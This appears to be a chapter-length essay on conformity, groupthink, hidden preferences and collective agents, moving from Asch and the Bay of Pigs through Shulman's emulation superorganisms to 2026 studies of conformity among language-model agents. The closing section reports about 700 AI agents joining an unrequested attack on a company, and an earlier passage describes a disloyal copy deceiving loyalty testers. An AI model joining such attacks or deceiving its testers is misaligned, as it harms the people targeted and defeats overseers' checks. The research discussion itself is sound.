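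If people conform only to avoid embarrassment, they should stop when the others can't find out their answers. Asch found that students made far fewer errors when they could write their answers down privately. Bond and Smith describe conformity in his experiments as mainly outward compliance, but they found no significant difference in conformity between experiments where the majority learned the participant's answer and those where it didn't. This comparison is a weak test, because only 14 of the 133 experiments hid the answers from the majority, and those 14 differed from the rest in other ways.

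When Asch interviewed his students afterwards, hardly any of those who had conformed said they had seen the lines as the majority did. Some admitted they had known the answer was wrong. Most said they had decided their own eyes must be mistaken because so many others disagreed. That may partly have been an excuse, since it is less embarrassing to admit to poor eyesight than to cowardice. But the inference was reasonable, because seven people reporting the same thing is normally good evidence, and the students had no reason to suspect that all seven were lying.

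When a question has no obvious answer, people come to believe what the group says. In the 1930s, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif showed people a fixed point of light in a dark room, where it seems to move, and asked how far it had moved. Their estimates converged when they gave them together, and they kept to roughly the group's figure when he later tested them alone.

The line experiments therefore mostly show people withholding or doubting a judgement they have already made. They are poor evidence that belonging to a group destroys the ability to judge, especially since a single dissenter restores most of the correct answers.

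Belonging to a group does make people more likely to go along with it, though. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard showed this in a 1955 version of Asch's experiment, where participants sat in separate booths and answered anonymously. When groups were promised a prize for making the fewest mistakes, their participants made about twice as many as those offered no prize. The prize gave members a common goal, and they followed the majority more closely even though they also had a reason to be accurate. Participants who wrote down their own answers before learning the others' made far fewer errors.

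### What copying does to a vote

Suppose 11 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 75 per cent of the time. With 101 voters, it is right about 98 per cent of the time. As with averaged estimates, adding people helps only to the extent that their errors are independent.

Now suppose that some of the 11 vote for whatever the first speaker says.

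| Members who copy the first speaker | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Three | 65% |
| Five | 60% |

In a group of eleven, if five people copy the first speaker, those six people always form a majority. The group is then right only as often as the first speaker is, however carefully the other five members think. An observer who saw a vote of nine to two would take it as strong evidence that the majority was right, although six of the nine votes came from one person's opinion.

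Copying helps if the first speaker knows much more than the others. If she were the only expert and were right 90 per cent of the time, the group would do better with five people copying her than with 11 independent votes. Groups usually have trouble identifying their experts in advance, and the most confident speaker may not be one. Honeybee scouts avoid the problem at first by inspecting sites for themselves.

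Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) looked for this effect in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, to estimate quantities such as the length of Switzerland's border with Italy. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, some learned nothing about one another's answers, some saw the group's average, and some saw everyone's estimates. When students saw the average or the individual estimates, their own estimates moved closer together and they grew more confident, but the group's average did not become significantly more accurate.

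Conformity can bring a group's judgements closer together without making their average more accurate. In an invented example, three people guess 80, 100 and 150 when the right answer is 100, so their average is 110. After comparing notes, each moves halfway towards the average, to 95, 105 and 130. Their average is still 110, but they now seem to agree on it much more closely, and the one person who was right is now wrong.

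In the same example, the average person's error falls from about 23 to about 13, so the result is less alarming than the title suggests. Simon Farrell reanalysed the Zurich data in 2011 and also reported that social influence had made individual students more accurate. Looking at other people's estimates therefore helps someone who wants a good estimate of her own, but a group that wants to combine its members' estimates should collect them before the members see each other's.

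Later experiments showed that influence can also improve the group's average. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, connected people in networks of 40. Where everyone had the same number of contacts, the average became more accurate, because the people furthest from the truth revised their estimates most. Where one person was connected to everyone else, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

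Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked a crowd of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires to answer questions alone, then had some of them discuss the questions in groups of five. The average answer from just four groups was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual answers. People could exchange reasons as well as numbers in discussion, and the groups were still independent of one another.

### Groupthink

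In April 1961, the United States landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro, and Castro's forces defeated them within three days. President John F. Kennedy's advisers were able men, but the plan had obvious flaws. One adviser, the historian Arthur Schlesinger, had opposed the plan in private and later blamed himself for saying so little in the meetings.

The psychologist Irving Janis used the case in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), along with the failure to prepare for an attack on Pearl Harbor and the escalation of the wars in Korea and Vietnam. He argued that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop examining the alternatives. They keep their doubts to themselves, treat silence as agreement, and put pressure on anyone who objects. Isolation, stress and a leader who makes his preference known all contribute, but Janis considered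 cohesion the main precondition.

Janis's evidence consisted of decisions he already knew had turned out badly, with a few successes for contrast. A reader who expects groupthink can also find signs of it in most meetings. Drawing on later records, Roderick Kramer concluded in 1998 that Kennedy had worried more about the political damage he would suffer by cancelling the Bay of Pigs invasion than about harmony among his advisers. If so, Kennedy miscalculated, and a more quarrelsome group might not have corrected him.

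Studies have given little support to Janis's claim that cohesion leads to groupthink. Matie Flowers (1977) varied how well group members knew each other and how their leader behaved. Groups whose leaders encouraged discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but how well the members knew each other made no clear difference. Carrie Leana (1985) found that members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of groups made up of strangers. Tetlock and colleagues (1992) coded historical accounts of Janis's own cases and some others, and found that faults in how a group was organised were associated with the symptoms of groupthink, but cohesion was not.

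In 1994, Mullen, Anthony and colleagues combined the experiments and found that groups held together by commitment to the task tended to make better decisions, while those held together by members' liking for one another tended to make worse ones when other conditions, such as a directive leader, were also present. One possible explanation is that people who value each other's company avoid arguments that could damage it, whereas people who want the task to succeed see more risk in leaving disagreements unspoken.

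In *Groupthink: Collective Delusions in Organizations and Markets* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou shows that a group can deceive itself even if no member cares what the others think of them. In his model, members get bad news about a shared project and can either face it or put it out of their minds. If they face it, the larger the losses they expect, the more dread they feel, whereas denying it makes them feel better but leads them to waste more effort on a failing project.

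For example, suppose that denial makes an employee waste effort worth 4. If his colleagues face the facts and stop investing, he will lose 2 when the firm fails. That is bearable, so he faces the facts too. If his colleagues carry on investing, he will lose 10. Thinking about that loss is worse than wasting 4, so he prefers denial. The same firm, with the same people and news, can therefore settle into either realism or delusion, and in each case nobody has a reason to change on his own.

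In Bénabou's model, denial spreads only when other people's denial makes things worse for me. If my colleagues' optimism makes them work harder at something disappointing but still worth doing, I benefit from their mistake. That makes the truth easier for me to face, so their denial doesn't spread to me.

In this model, the members' shared stake in the outcome damages their judgement. An employee who could easily sell his shares and leave would have less to dread and less reason to ignore bad news. Tying members' fates together removes the conflicts of interest between them, but it might also make them worse at recognising failure. Bénabou shows only that this is possible. He illustrates the model with corporate and financial disasters, but those could have had other causes.

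### Hidden preferences

Fear can make a group appear to agree when its members don't. The economist Timur Kuran calls misrepresenting one's preferences because of social pressure "preference falsification". In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) and earlier articles, he uses it to explain why governments that seem to have everyone's support can fall within weeks.

He assumes that each person who dislikes the government will protest openly once enough others do. In a group of ten such citizens, suppose one will protest whatever happens, two will join if at least two people are already protesting, and the other seven need three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine protesters respectively. On the first day one person protests, and nobody joins him because nobody is willing to be the second.

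Suppose that one of the people who needed two companions becomes slightly angrier or braver and now needs only one. She joins the first protester. Seeing two people protest brings in a third, the third brings in a fourth, and so on until the government has ten open opponents instead of one.

In September 1989, the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig, in communist East Germany, drew only a few thousand people. About 70,000 marched on 9 October, and a month later the Berlin Wall opened. Kuran cites a survey that asked East Germans whether they had expected a peaceful revolution a year before it happened. Only 5 per cent said they had, while 76 per cent said it had come as a complete surprise. The people who brought the government down did not know how many others wanted to do the same.

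Other explanations for the timing don't rule out Kuran's. For example, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had made it fairly clear that his troops would not rescue East Germany's government, which would have lowered everybody's threshold at once. A greater weakness is that nobody can measure the thresholds beforehand, so the theory can explain almost any revolution afterwards. Kuran accepts this and argues that it is why such revolutions will keep surprising people.

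East Germany was cohesive for decades in the sense that its citizens mostly obeyed and carried out its plans, although it also needed a wall to keep them in. This is some evidence for Spinoza's view that suppressing opinions makes peace insecure, but it also shows that the insecurity can go unnoticed for forty years. Meanwhile, the suppression harms the rulers, because they can no longer learn from their subjects which policies are failing.

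Kuran also describes a slower effect, in which fewer people think of certain arguments in private because they never hear them in public, and their children may not think of them at all. Controlling what people say can then lead to controlling what they believe, without persuading anybody.

### Cohesive groups that argue

Groups often decide badly because their members talk mainly about what they all already know. Psychologists study this with a task called a hidden profile, in which each member gets different information about several candidates for a job. Each member's information favours the wrong candidate, so the group can identify the best one only by combining what its members know.

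In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) gave such a task to 135 groups of three. Groups whose members all favoured the same wrong candidate beforehand hardly ever found the best one. Groups that began with a disagreement did better, even if no member had started with the right answer, because they discussed the candidates more thoroughly. They did better still if one member had favoured the best candidate from the start.

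A group can't get the same benefit just by telling somebody to object. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared people who sincerely disagreed with people playing devil's advocate, and found that the sincere dissenters led the others to think of more original ideas. A group that has trained its members not to disagree may therefore find it hard to replace sincere dissent with a procedure.

When a group's norm is to think critically, members can conform by doing so and show loyalty by disagreeing. In *Quality of decision making and group norms* (2001), Postmes, Spears and Cihangir had some groups make a poster together, to encourage consensus, and had others debate a controversial proposal, to encourage criticism. The groups then worked on a hidden profile, a task in which members must pool information that only some of them hold to find the best option. Those with the critical norm made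 better decisions, largely because they placed less value on information that everybody already shared.

Dominic Packer proposes that members who identify strongly with a group are often the most willing to challenge it if they think it is harming itself. People who care less can keep quiet or leave. In his studies, strongly identified students were more willing to speak against a group norm after thinking about how it harmed the group than after thinking about how it harmed them personally. Kesebir emphasises a different effect of identification, but both can occur in the same person. Because the group is hers, a loyal member goes along with it on most things but objects when she thinks it is in danger.

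Ainsworth, Baumeister and Vohs (2016) reviewed a wide range of research and concluded that groups do better when members remain distinct, with their own roles and responsibilities. When members blend into the group, they tend to put in less effort and fail to pool what they know. In a surgical team, for example, the anaesthetist and the surgeon share a purpose, but the patient is safer if each forms an opinion that the other can't overrule by seniority alone.

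Brian Mullen and Carolyn Copper combined 49 studies in 1994 and found that cohesive groups also performed slightly better on average, mostly because of commitment to the task rather than friendship or pride. Success seemed to affect cohesion more than the reverse. Beal and colleagues (2003) found a stronger relationship between cohesion and performance in groups whose members had to work closely together. Most of this research is about sports teams, soldiers and work crews, so it is better evidence of how groups carry out plans than of how they choose them.

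Cohesion makes people keep more closely to whatever their group expects, which can be good or bad for the group. In 1954, Stanley Seashore reported on 228 work groups in a factory that made heavy machinery. Workers within a cohesive group produced more similar amounts than workers within a loose one. Cohesive groups that trusted the company worked fast, and those that didn't worked slowly.

Cohesion is most likely to harm a decision when members expect agreement from one another, have different information that they need to pool, and hear the leader's opinion before giving their own. It does much less harm when they have written down their views first, when at least one person has already disagreed openly, or when they have already made the decision and only have to carry it out.

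Janis thought Kennedy had learned this by October 1962, when he and many of the same advisers had to respond to Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy stayed away from some of the meetings so that people would talk freely, brought in outside experts, and had his brother Robert challenge every proposal. The group considered an air strike and an invasion before it settled on a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. However, Kennedy agreed on the secret part of the bargain, the removal of American missiles from Turkey, with only a handful of advisers, and most of the rest of the committee didn't know about it.

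## Collective agents made of copied minds and what they would value

Kennedy had to choose his advisers from the people available, and each had his own ambitions and doubts. If he could have filled the committee with copies of the adviser he trusted most, it would have been more united, though perhaps not wiser.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) asks what would happen if people could make groups like this from emulations. An emulation is a hypothetical software copy of a particular person's brain that could do that person's work. Nobody has made one, though Shulman cites a 2008 study suggesting that it might be possible by the middle of this century. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations, each ready to sacrifice itself for the group's shared aims.

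### Why copies might take over

Shulman's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Emulations are software, so people can copy, save and delete them cheaply.
2. Every copy starts with the skills and motives of the emulation it came from, so testers can examine a few copies and learn what the rest will be like.
3. Copies that share aims and accept their own deletion don't have to guard against one another, and they allow uses of their labour that self-interested emulations would resist.
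4. Groups of such copies therefore get more work out of the same computers.
5. If nobody restrains competition, the groups that get more work out of computers end up with most of them.
6. So most emulations will belong to superorganisms.

Much of the extra output comes from deletion. Suppose an emulated clerk works 12 hours in every 24 and processes five forms an hour on average, but ten in her best hour. She completes 60 forms a day. If her employer saves her at the start of that hour and runs a fresh copy every hour, the copies complete 240 forms a day on the same computer. The employer also deletes each copy when its hour ends, which makes 24 deletions a day, and a clerk who feared this would try to escape.

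Shulman thinks the gains from training could be even larger. A company could teach thousands of copies by different methods, make the most successful one the template for the next round, and delete the others. It could select for loyalty in the same way, by putting copies through staged temptations and using only the version that passed. Because experience might later change a copy's values, the group would replace each one after it had worked for a short time.

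In a competitive market, employers would keep adding emulations until each earned only enough to rent its computer. If the rent is 10 a day and a superorganism's copy can earn 12 on the same machine, the superorganism can offer 11 in rent, and emulations that earn 10 can no longer afford to run. A government could ban superorganisms, but Shulman expects an economy of emulations to double in size perhaps every few weeks, so a country with a ban might soon be much weaker than one without. Superorganisms might also be more willing to start a war. Ordinary people would dread a first strike that destroyed the enemy but killed 90 per cent of their own side, while a superorganism could replace its dead from saved copies.

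The argument only requires that enough people accept deletion to start with. In a 2009 survey, philosophers considered a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly more of them thought that the traveller survives than that he dies. Someone who thinks he survives might regard being deleted and replaced with last night's copy as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of death, because their remaining copies will carry on with what they care about.

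Shulman thinks such groups could either ruin the future or rescue it. One loyal copy for every resident would be enough to police a country in extraordinary detail, whether to uphold a liberal constitution or to make a tyranny permanent. Even without a tyrant, competition between groups could do great damage. If a software change raised output but made emulations care about different things, groups might have to adopt it or fail. After many such changes, the emulations might have lost everything that people value.

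Superorganisms could enforce treaties between states that don't trust each other. Each state would contribute copies to joint inspection teams. The inspectors could look anywhere but could send only short, public messages, and any of them could report a violation. Afterwards the team would return to its saved state and forget what it had seen, so neither side would be letting in spies. States could use this system to ban dangerous weapons or to limit the competition that Shulman fears.

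### What Hanson doubts

The economist Robin Hanson (2011), in *Shulman On Superorgs*, agrees that shared values help people coordinate, but doubts that they help very much or that groups can maintain them without much effort. He observes that values are more alike within small units than within large ones, both in nature and in human organisations. For example, the members of a firm agree more than the citizens of a nation do. Even people with identical values can coordinate badly, for instance because they don't know what the others are doing.

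This historical pattern is weaker evidence about copies, since no nation has ever consisted of copies of one person. But Hanson's point about learning applies to them directly. Copies that adapt to different jobs become different from each other, and there may be no easy way to merge their minds afterwards. A group that keeps returning to a single version would lose much of what its members learn. Shulman suggests saving a new version once a copy has learned what it needs for a task. But a company with 500 specialisms would then need 500 versions, each with experiences the others lack, and it would have to check the loyalty of every one.

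Hanson also argues that property rights, contracts and trade could produce most of the gains cheaply. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that each copy will stop running when it can no longer pay for its computer. A copy that reaches that point will have a reason to break the agreement, like the soldier who drew an unlucky lot, so somebody has to enforce it. Hanson replies that emulations would need the law anyway to protect them from copies of other people, and that extending it to copies of the same person would add little to the cost.

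A copy in Shulman's group doesn't want to escape, while a copy under Hanson's contracts may want to but can't. One reader of Hanson's post adds that it matters which values the copies share. A selfish man and his copy would fight over the last computer, despite having identical characters, because each wants to save himself. A group could let its members differ about almost everything else if they all put the group before themselves.

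Hanson concludes that emulations might form somewhat larger organisations than people do, but that nothing Shulman describes would make those organisations grow to include everyone. This seems right for ordinary business, where a contract can replace loyalty, but less convincing for war, because no court can make a population accept 90 per cent losses.

### Breeding hens for the cage

A group of copies gets its cohesion by choosing who its members will be. The groups in earlier sections mostly had to manage the members they already had, by eating their eggs, punishing deserters or making them chant. Animal breeders have tried similar selection with hens, which peck one another in crowded cages, sometimes to death.

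*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment, begun in 1982, in which the American geneticist William Muir bred White Leghorn chickens to live in shared cages. He housed each cock's daughters together and kept or rejected each family as a whole, based on how the group had done. Between the second and sixth generations, the share of hens that died within a year fell from 68 to 8.8 per cent. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days, and the total weight of eggs per hen rose from 5.1 to 13.4 kilograms. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation.

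Muir also kept an unselected line for comparison, but housed those hens one to a cage, so these figures don't show that choosing families works better than choosing individual birds. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) reports a direct comparison starting from the same population, in which choosing groups greatly improved survival, while choosing the best individual hens made it worse.

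The reason, according to *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* (2023), is that the most productive hens in a coop are also the nastiest. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, express a hen's full genetic effect in a cage of *n* birds as

A_D + (n − 1)A_S

where A_D is the effect of her genes on her own output and A_S is their effect on the output of each cage-mate. Suppose that in a cage of nine, a hen who pecks lays 20 more eggs a year but costs each of the other eight birds five eggs. Her full effect is 20 − 8 × 5, or a loss of 20 eggs. A breeder who counts only her own eggs will choose her, and the next generation will contain more hens like her.

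If all nine birds were clones of this hen, each would gain 20 eggs by pecking and lose 40 by being pecked. A breeder could then reject them by looking at any one bird's record. Ellen and colleagues confirm that choosing individuals from groups of clones always moves a trait in the intended direction. Keeping birds with relatives that aren't clones can also help. In Muir and colleagues' experiment with quail, the breeders chose birds by the same method in both groups, but weight rose about ten times as fast over the generations when the birds lived with relatives as when they lived with unrelated birds.

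Muir's hens therefore became peaceful without anyone preventing them from judging for themselves. But selection can change more than the breeder intends. In a Dutch experiment that Ellen and colleagues describe, hens bred for survival also became less fearful, and their brain chemistry changed. The benefit was also inconsistent. The selected hens outlived an unselected line by 13 days in the first generation and 19 in the sixth, but died 12 days sooner in the fifth, and survival varied a lot between locations. A copy that is loyal in the test room might likewise behave differently elsewhere. Hanson suspects that selecting people for extreme loyalty would also make their minds less agile, though he has no measurements of this.

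Unlike Muir, Shulman's groups would also delete each copy before its values could change. A copy may reason freely about forms or tax law during its hour of work, but if it began to doubt the group's aims, it wouldn't have time to reach a conclusion. That limits its judgement, even if the person it was copied from agreed to the arrangement. A superorganism that relied only on careful selection could let its members think for themselves, but would have to accept that some would eventually change their minds.

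### A thousand copies of one mistake

A thousand copies of one adviser have the same memories and habits of thought, so they tend to make the same mistakes, much like people who all copy the first speaker. But they can correct some of each other's errors, because each can look at different evidence.

We can separate the two kinds of error in an invented example. Suppose each member of a group estimates some quantity. Errors due to the evidence a member happens to see have a variance of 4, and errors due to the way that person thinks have a variance of 1. If *n* members each see different evidence, and they are equal numbers of copies of *k* different people, the variance of their average estimate is

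4/n + 1/k

| Group | Variance of the average |
|---|---|
| One person | 5 |
| 100 copies of one person | 1.04 |
| Ten copies of each of ten people | 0.14 |
| 100 different people | 0.05 |

Copying removes most of the error from limited evidence, but a million copies of one person could never get below 1. Ten originals would remove most of what remains. (The table flatters groups of different people, who often went to the same schools and share some of the same mistakes.)

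Testing for loyalty has the same weakness. If a disloyal emulation can deceive its testers, they will approve every copy of it, and the whole group will be disloyal in the same way at the same time. In an army of different people, by contrast, one soldier's disloyalty is only weak evidence that another is disloyal.

A group of copies could reduce the danger by training its members differently and letting them work apart for years, but they might then disagree about aims as well as facts. Breeders face a similar choice, because keeping only the best families produces quick results but causes inbreeding and loses genes that might have been useful later. Muir and colleagues found that selection in their quail would be nearly as effective if the group's performance made up only 20 per cent of the weight and the individual's made up the rest.

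### Minds that merge

Copies are still separate minds, and each could in principle betray the others. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) consider joining minds so that no separate member remains who could betray the rest. Nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain, and when surgeons cut them, each half can behave as though it had knowledge and preferences of its own. Sotala and Valpola suggest that connecting two brains densely enough might do the reverse and combine two minds into one. The natural connection has at least 200 million fibres, while the implants they describe had about a hundred electrodes at most, but they think engineers could close this gap by improving existing techniques. They also consider connecting emulations in software, or linking people through an artificial extension of the brain, which they prefer to joining brains directly.

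If an economist and a physicist merged their minds, the new mind could notice a link between their subjects that neither would have thought to ask about. Merging would also end free-riding, since no separate member would remain to gain at the group's expense. Even two minds with different goals might merge as a kind of alliance, with the new mind pursuing both goals. Sotala and Valpola give the example of one mind that promotes Finland's economy and another that promotes Sweden's. Neither could break the agreement as an ordinary ally can, because neither would still exist separately.

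Minds have to trust each other before they merge. An enemy could build a flawed mind to join the group and damage it. People can also be mistaken about what they want. Two communists might merge and then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist, or that one of them no longer believes in communism. Merging therefore can't guarantee agreement about aims, and the disagreement may just continue inside the merged mind.

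Merging minds could also remove a check on error. The merged economist and physicist would have all the evidence that either had, but if they had only one train of thought, they couldn't work through a problem separately and compare answers. Sotala and Valpola think a merged mind might instead have several trains of thought drawing on the same memories. Those would be more independent, though a false memory would mislead them all.

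Sotala and Valpola, like Shulman, expect competition to favour people who don't mind losing their identity. If employers could copy workers without limit, they might all choose the best one, even if she were only 0.1 per cent better than the next. So if merging gave even a slight advantage, someone willing to merge could be copied millions of times. Sotala and Valpola also suggest that the simplest goal might do best in the long run, because a mind that wants only to multiply has more options than one that also wants to protect a particular landmark.

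### What thinking bees would value

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin considered how a creature's way of life might shape its conscience. He wrote that if people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. He thought such people would still have a sense of right and wrong, but that it would approve of different acts.

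The philosopher Henry Sidgwick replied in 1872 that a superior bee would surely want "a milder solution of the population question". He assumed that a bee able to reason could criticise the duties she had grown up with. Darwin quoted this in his second edition but doubted it, since human societies had often dealt with the same problem by killing infant girls.

A colony of thinking bees could get its values from three sources, which are easy to confuse because they usually operate together. It might combine what its members care about, so that if most bees came to love clover, the colony would plant more of it.

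Selection could also shape the colony's values. Colonies whose bees felt a duty to kill their brothers might survive the winter more often than colonies whose bees fed their brothers. After enough winters, nearly every bee would feel this duty, and a vote would accurately reflect it. The policy would then look like the bees' own choice, although the bees who might have voted differently had died out.

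The way a colony makes decisions can favour some values over others. If it adopts whichever proposal first reaches a quorum, it will tend to choose plans that are easy to explain in a dance, even if no bee cares about simplicity. In Pettit's human example, a company could intend a sacrifice that each of its workers opposed.

In a group of copies, the founders' choice of whom to copy replaces many generations of selection. The group may then represent its members' wishes perfectly, because the founders chose members who already had those wishes.

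### Agents made of agents

Economists standardly combine members' values by taking a weighted sum. John Harsanyi proved that a group must value outcomes this way if the group and its members all meet certain conditions of rationality, and the group is indifferent between two outcomes whenever all its members are.

Maximising a weighted sum of the members' values can give strange results. Suppose Ada wants music and Ben wants gardens, each values every extra hour spent on their project equally, and they have 100 hours to divide. If Ada's weight is 0.51 and Ben's is 0.49, the group spends all 100 hours on music. If their weights are equal, every split is equally good to the group, and a tiny bribe could decide which it chooses. A more common assumption is that each extra hour is worth less than the last. If value rises with the square root of the hours and the weights are 0.6 for Ada and 0.4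 for Ben, the group spends about 69 hours on music and 31 on gardens.

A more serious difficulty is that the group has to ask its members what they want, so Ben can get more hours by exaggerating how much gardens matter to him. And if he learns he will get nothing, he has no reason to stay.

The theory of coalitional agency starts from this difficulty. It describes an agent as a coalition of smaller agents, each of which may itself be a coalition. The members bargain over a procedure that will give them little to gain by lying, instead of merging their values into one sum. When two children share a cake, for example, one can cut and the other choose. Under the theory, larger groups could use different methods for different problems. Members could bet on questions of fact, so that those who were usually right gained influence. They could also bid for the right to carry out a plan, and would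 not want to bid more than they expected it to earn.

The copies could choose their goal by drawing one vote at random. With 51 votes for music and 49 for gardens, each side would have roughly an even chance of getting everything. Both sides might prefer to vote for a compromise, such as 51 hours of music and 49 of gardens, which a weighted sum would not have produced.

Critics of the theory reply that two agents who could bargain perfectly would still do best to merge into one with a weighted sum of their values, because any other arrangement would miss some possible benefit. This is a good objection if neither agent can lie or break the agreement. The theory is only a sketch, and nobody has proved that bargaining members would arrive at the procedures it recommends. But it does give members a continuing role, because a group that relies on their bets and votes needs them to have their own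 opinions.

In *Hierarchical Agency*, a conversation with the AI system Claude, Jan Kulveit looks for a mathematical theory that describes a group and its members in the same terms. A company consists of departments, which consist of people, and it is often useful to predict all of them by asking what they believe and want. Kulveit wants the theory to cover conflicts between these levels, including cases where a group gains power to act at its members' expense or tries to make them more loyal for its own purposes. Ideally, it would also express what it means for a group to be kind to its members. He compares this to a person with conflicting desires, who can either suppress them or try to find an arrangement that suits most of them.

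Kulveit describes what such a theory should do but does not offer one. A reviewer of his post proposed a very simple model of part of it, in which a choice counts as intended if some beliefs and desires would make it better than every alternative. If two players can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a coin, both may toss. Each may have good reason to, if he expects his opponent to anticipate anything else. But they can't have intended it as a pair, because tossing both coins gives an even mixture of four results, and whatever the pair wanted, it could do at least as well by choosing the best of the four. So two agents don't always form a larger one, and this test can distinguish the pairs that do from those that don't without considering how natural selection acts on the group, which Gardner and Grafen's condition requires.

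Both proposals are useful mainly for asking how a group might treat its members, and neither predicts what a collective would value. A weighted sum leaves out how members are treated. It includes how many hours Ben gets, for example, but not whether anyone will ask him again next year.

### What competition leaves

Shulman fears that competition would eliminate everything people care about. The opposite view is that competition produced our values. People who helped one another did better than people who fought, so kindness and loyalty spread. Anger at cheats spread too, because it stopped them from ruining cooperation. A world of competing AI systems or emulations might develop similar values for the same reasons.

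This would happen only if nobody were so powerful that he didn't need the others. They must also have something to gain from dealing with one another, communicate well and remember who cheated. Finally, they must be unable to work out on each occasion whether cheating would benefit them, because otherwise they wouldn't need general rules such as "don't steal".

A superorganism of copies would not meet several of these conditions. Its members wouldn't need a reputation for honesty if the group could inspect their minds, and they would have little use for forgiveness or gratitude if none of them lived longer than an hour. Relations between superorganisms would be more like relations between people, if no group was much stronger than the rest. We might therefore expect such a group to keep its promises to other groups while treating its own members in ways most people would find appalling.

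A group that grows by persuasion will usually have values that many people can accept, because nobody joins a collective that cares only about paper clips unless they like paper clips or get something else in return. Copying removes this safeguard, since a group can make all its members from one willing person.

### Would it value its members' autonomy?

Autonomy here means a member's freedom to decide what to live for and act on it. A superorganism like Shulman's would probably not value autonomy for its own sake. Combining its members' values would give autonomy no weight, because the founders chose people who didn't want it. Competition would also discourage it, since a group that let its copies retire would need more computers for the same work. Voting wouldn't protect it either. If every copy had a vote, whoever controlled the copying could create a majority. If all the copies of one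 person shared a vote, no single copy would have much say.

Even if the members sincerely said they were content, this would be no better evidence that the arrangement is right than the approval of Darwin's bees would be, because their testers selected them for saying so.

A collective that wants to succeed at anything difficult has to notice its own mistakes. Identical copies are bad at this, so the group has a practical reason to include different people, give them time to reach their own conclusions, and listen when they disagree. This is a strong argument for protecting members' judgement about facts and plans, but a much weaker one for protecting their autonomy. The group could consult dissenters carefully without letting them leave or live as they please, and it could delete them afterwards.

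A better defence of autonomy depends on who starts the group. Shulman recommends selecting and testing the earliest emulations for benevolence, before competition can change them. Founders who cared about autonomy could copy people who shared that concern and would refuse to delete an unwilling colleague. The stability that makes a cruel superorganism dangerous would then help to preserve that concern. Such a group would get less work out of its computers than a ruthless one, so it might not survive unrestricted competition. It could survive if the leading groups agreed on limits, and joint inspection teams could enforce bans on both unwilling deletion and weapons.

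## How groups of language-model agents have behaved

Companies already run thousands of copies of the same AI system at once, though nobody has copied a human mind. A language model is a program that has learned to write by training on a huge amount of text. It becomes an agent when other software lets it act, for example by sending messages or running code.

Philosophers disagree about whether a language-model agent makes judgements as people do. We can still compare what an agent concludes, in its answer or its written reasoning, with what it then does, and see how other agents affect both. Researchers published several such experiments in 2026. In July of that year, about 700 agents joined an attack on a company that nobody had asked them to attack.

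### Following a majority of copies

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from gun control versus gun rights to cats versus dogs. Each group had 50 agents running the same model. At each step, the experimenters picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the others' opinions, and asked which of the two opinions in the pair it supported. The agent saw no arguments and remembered nothing from earlier steps.

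One pair of opinions was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups running Google's Gemma 3 27B moved towards the first opinion whenever they started evenly split. When 35 of the 50 agents started with the second opinion, some groups ended up with the first and some with the second. When 45 started with the second, almost every group stayed with it. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, groups running the same model always returned to renewable energy, no matter how few agents supported it at first.

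A single formula fitted nearly all the models and opinions. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion is

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here m is the share of the group that supports the first opinion minus the share that supports the second, and tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h measures its own bias towards the first opinion.

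Suppose that β is 2 and the bias is weak, at 0.1. In an evenly split group, an agent chooses the favoured opinion 60 per cent of the time, so that opinion gains supporters. If only five of the 50 agents hold it, an agent chooses it 6 per cent of the time. This is less than the 10 per cent who already hold it, so it loses supporters until about two are left. The tipping point in this example is about 20 supporters. With a stronger bias of 0.5, an agent would choose the favoured opinion 23 per cent of the time even with only five supporters, and the group would return to it.

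A group of language-model agents can get stuck on an opinion it would not have reached from an even split, if the model's bias between the two opinions is weak enough. This was true of more than 60 per cent of opinion pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for a version of Google's Gemini and 30 per cent for one of OpenAI's ChatGPT models. De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their opinion, then removed them. On gender, 35 of these agents changed the opinion of a group of 50, which kept its new opinion after they were removed. On energy, even 225 of them had no lasting effect. Where a model's bias was weak, an added group less than a tenth the size of the original could sometimes cause a lasting change.

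De Marzo and colleagues call these results "misaligned", but the term would also cover a group that switches from pizza to pasta. The agents also had unusually little basis for resisting the majority. They did not know what they had answered before, most had no chance to reason first, and the only information they received was the list of other agents' opinions. A person in that position might also take the list as a hint. When asked alone, an agent gives its usual answer again, so the majority has not damaged whatever produces that answer.

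Models are harder to sway when a question has a right answer, though having an ally does not always help them as it helped Asch's students. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) gives the percentage of cases in which models went along with a wrong answer from a group of seven peers, some of whom might dissent:

| Peers who dissent | Small models | Medium models | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8 | 10.4 | 7.1 |
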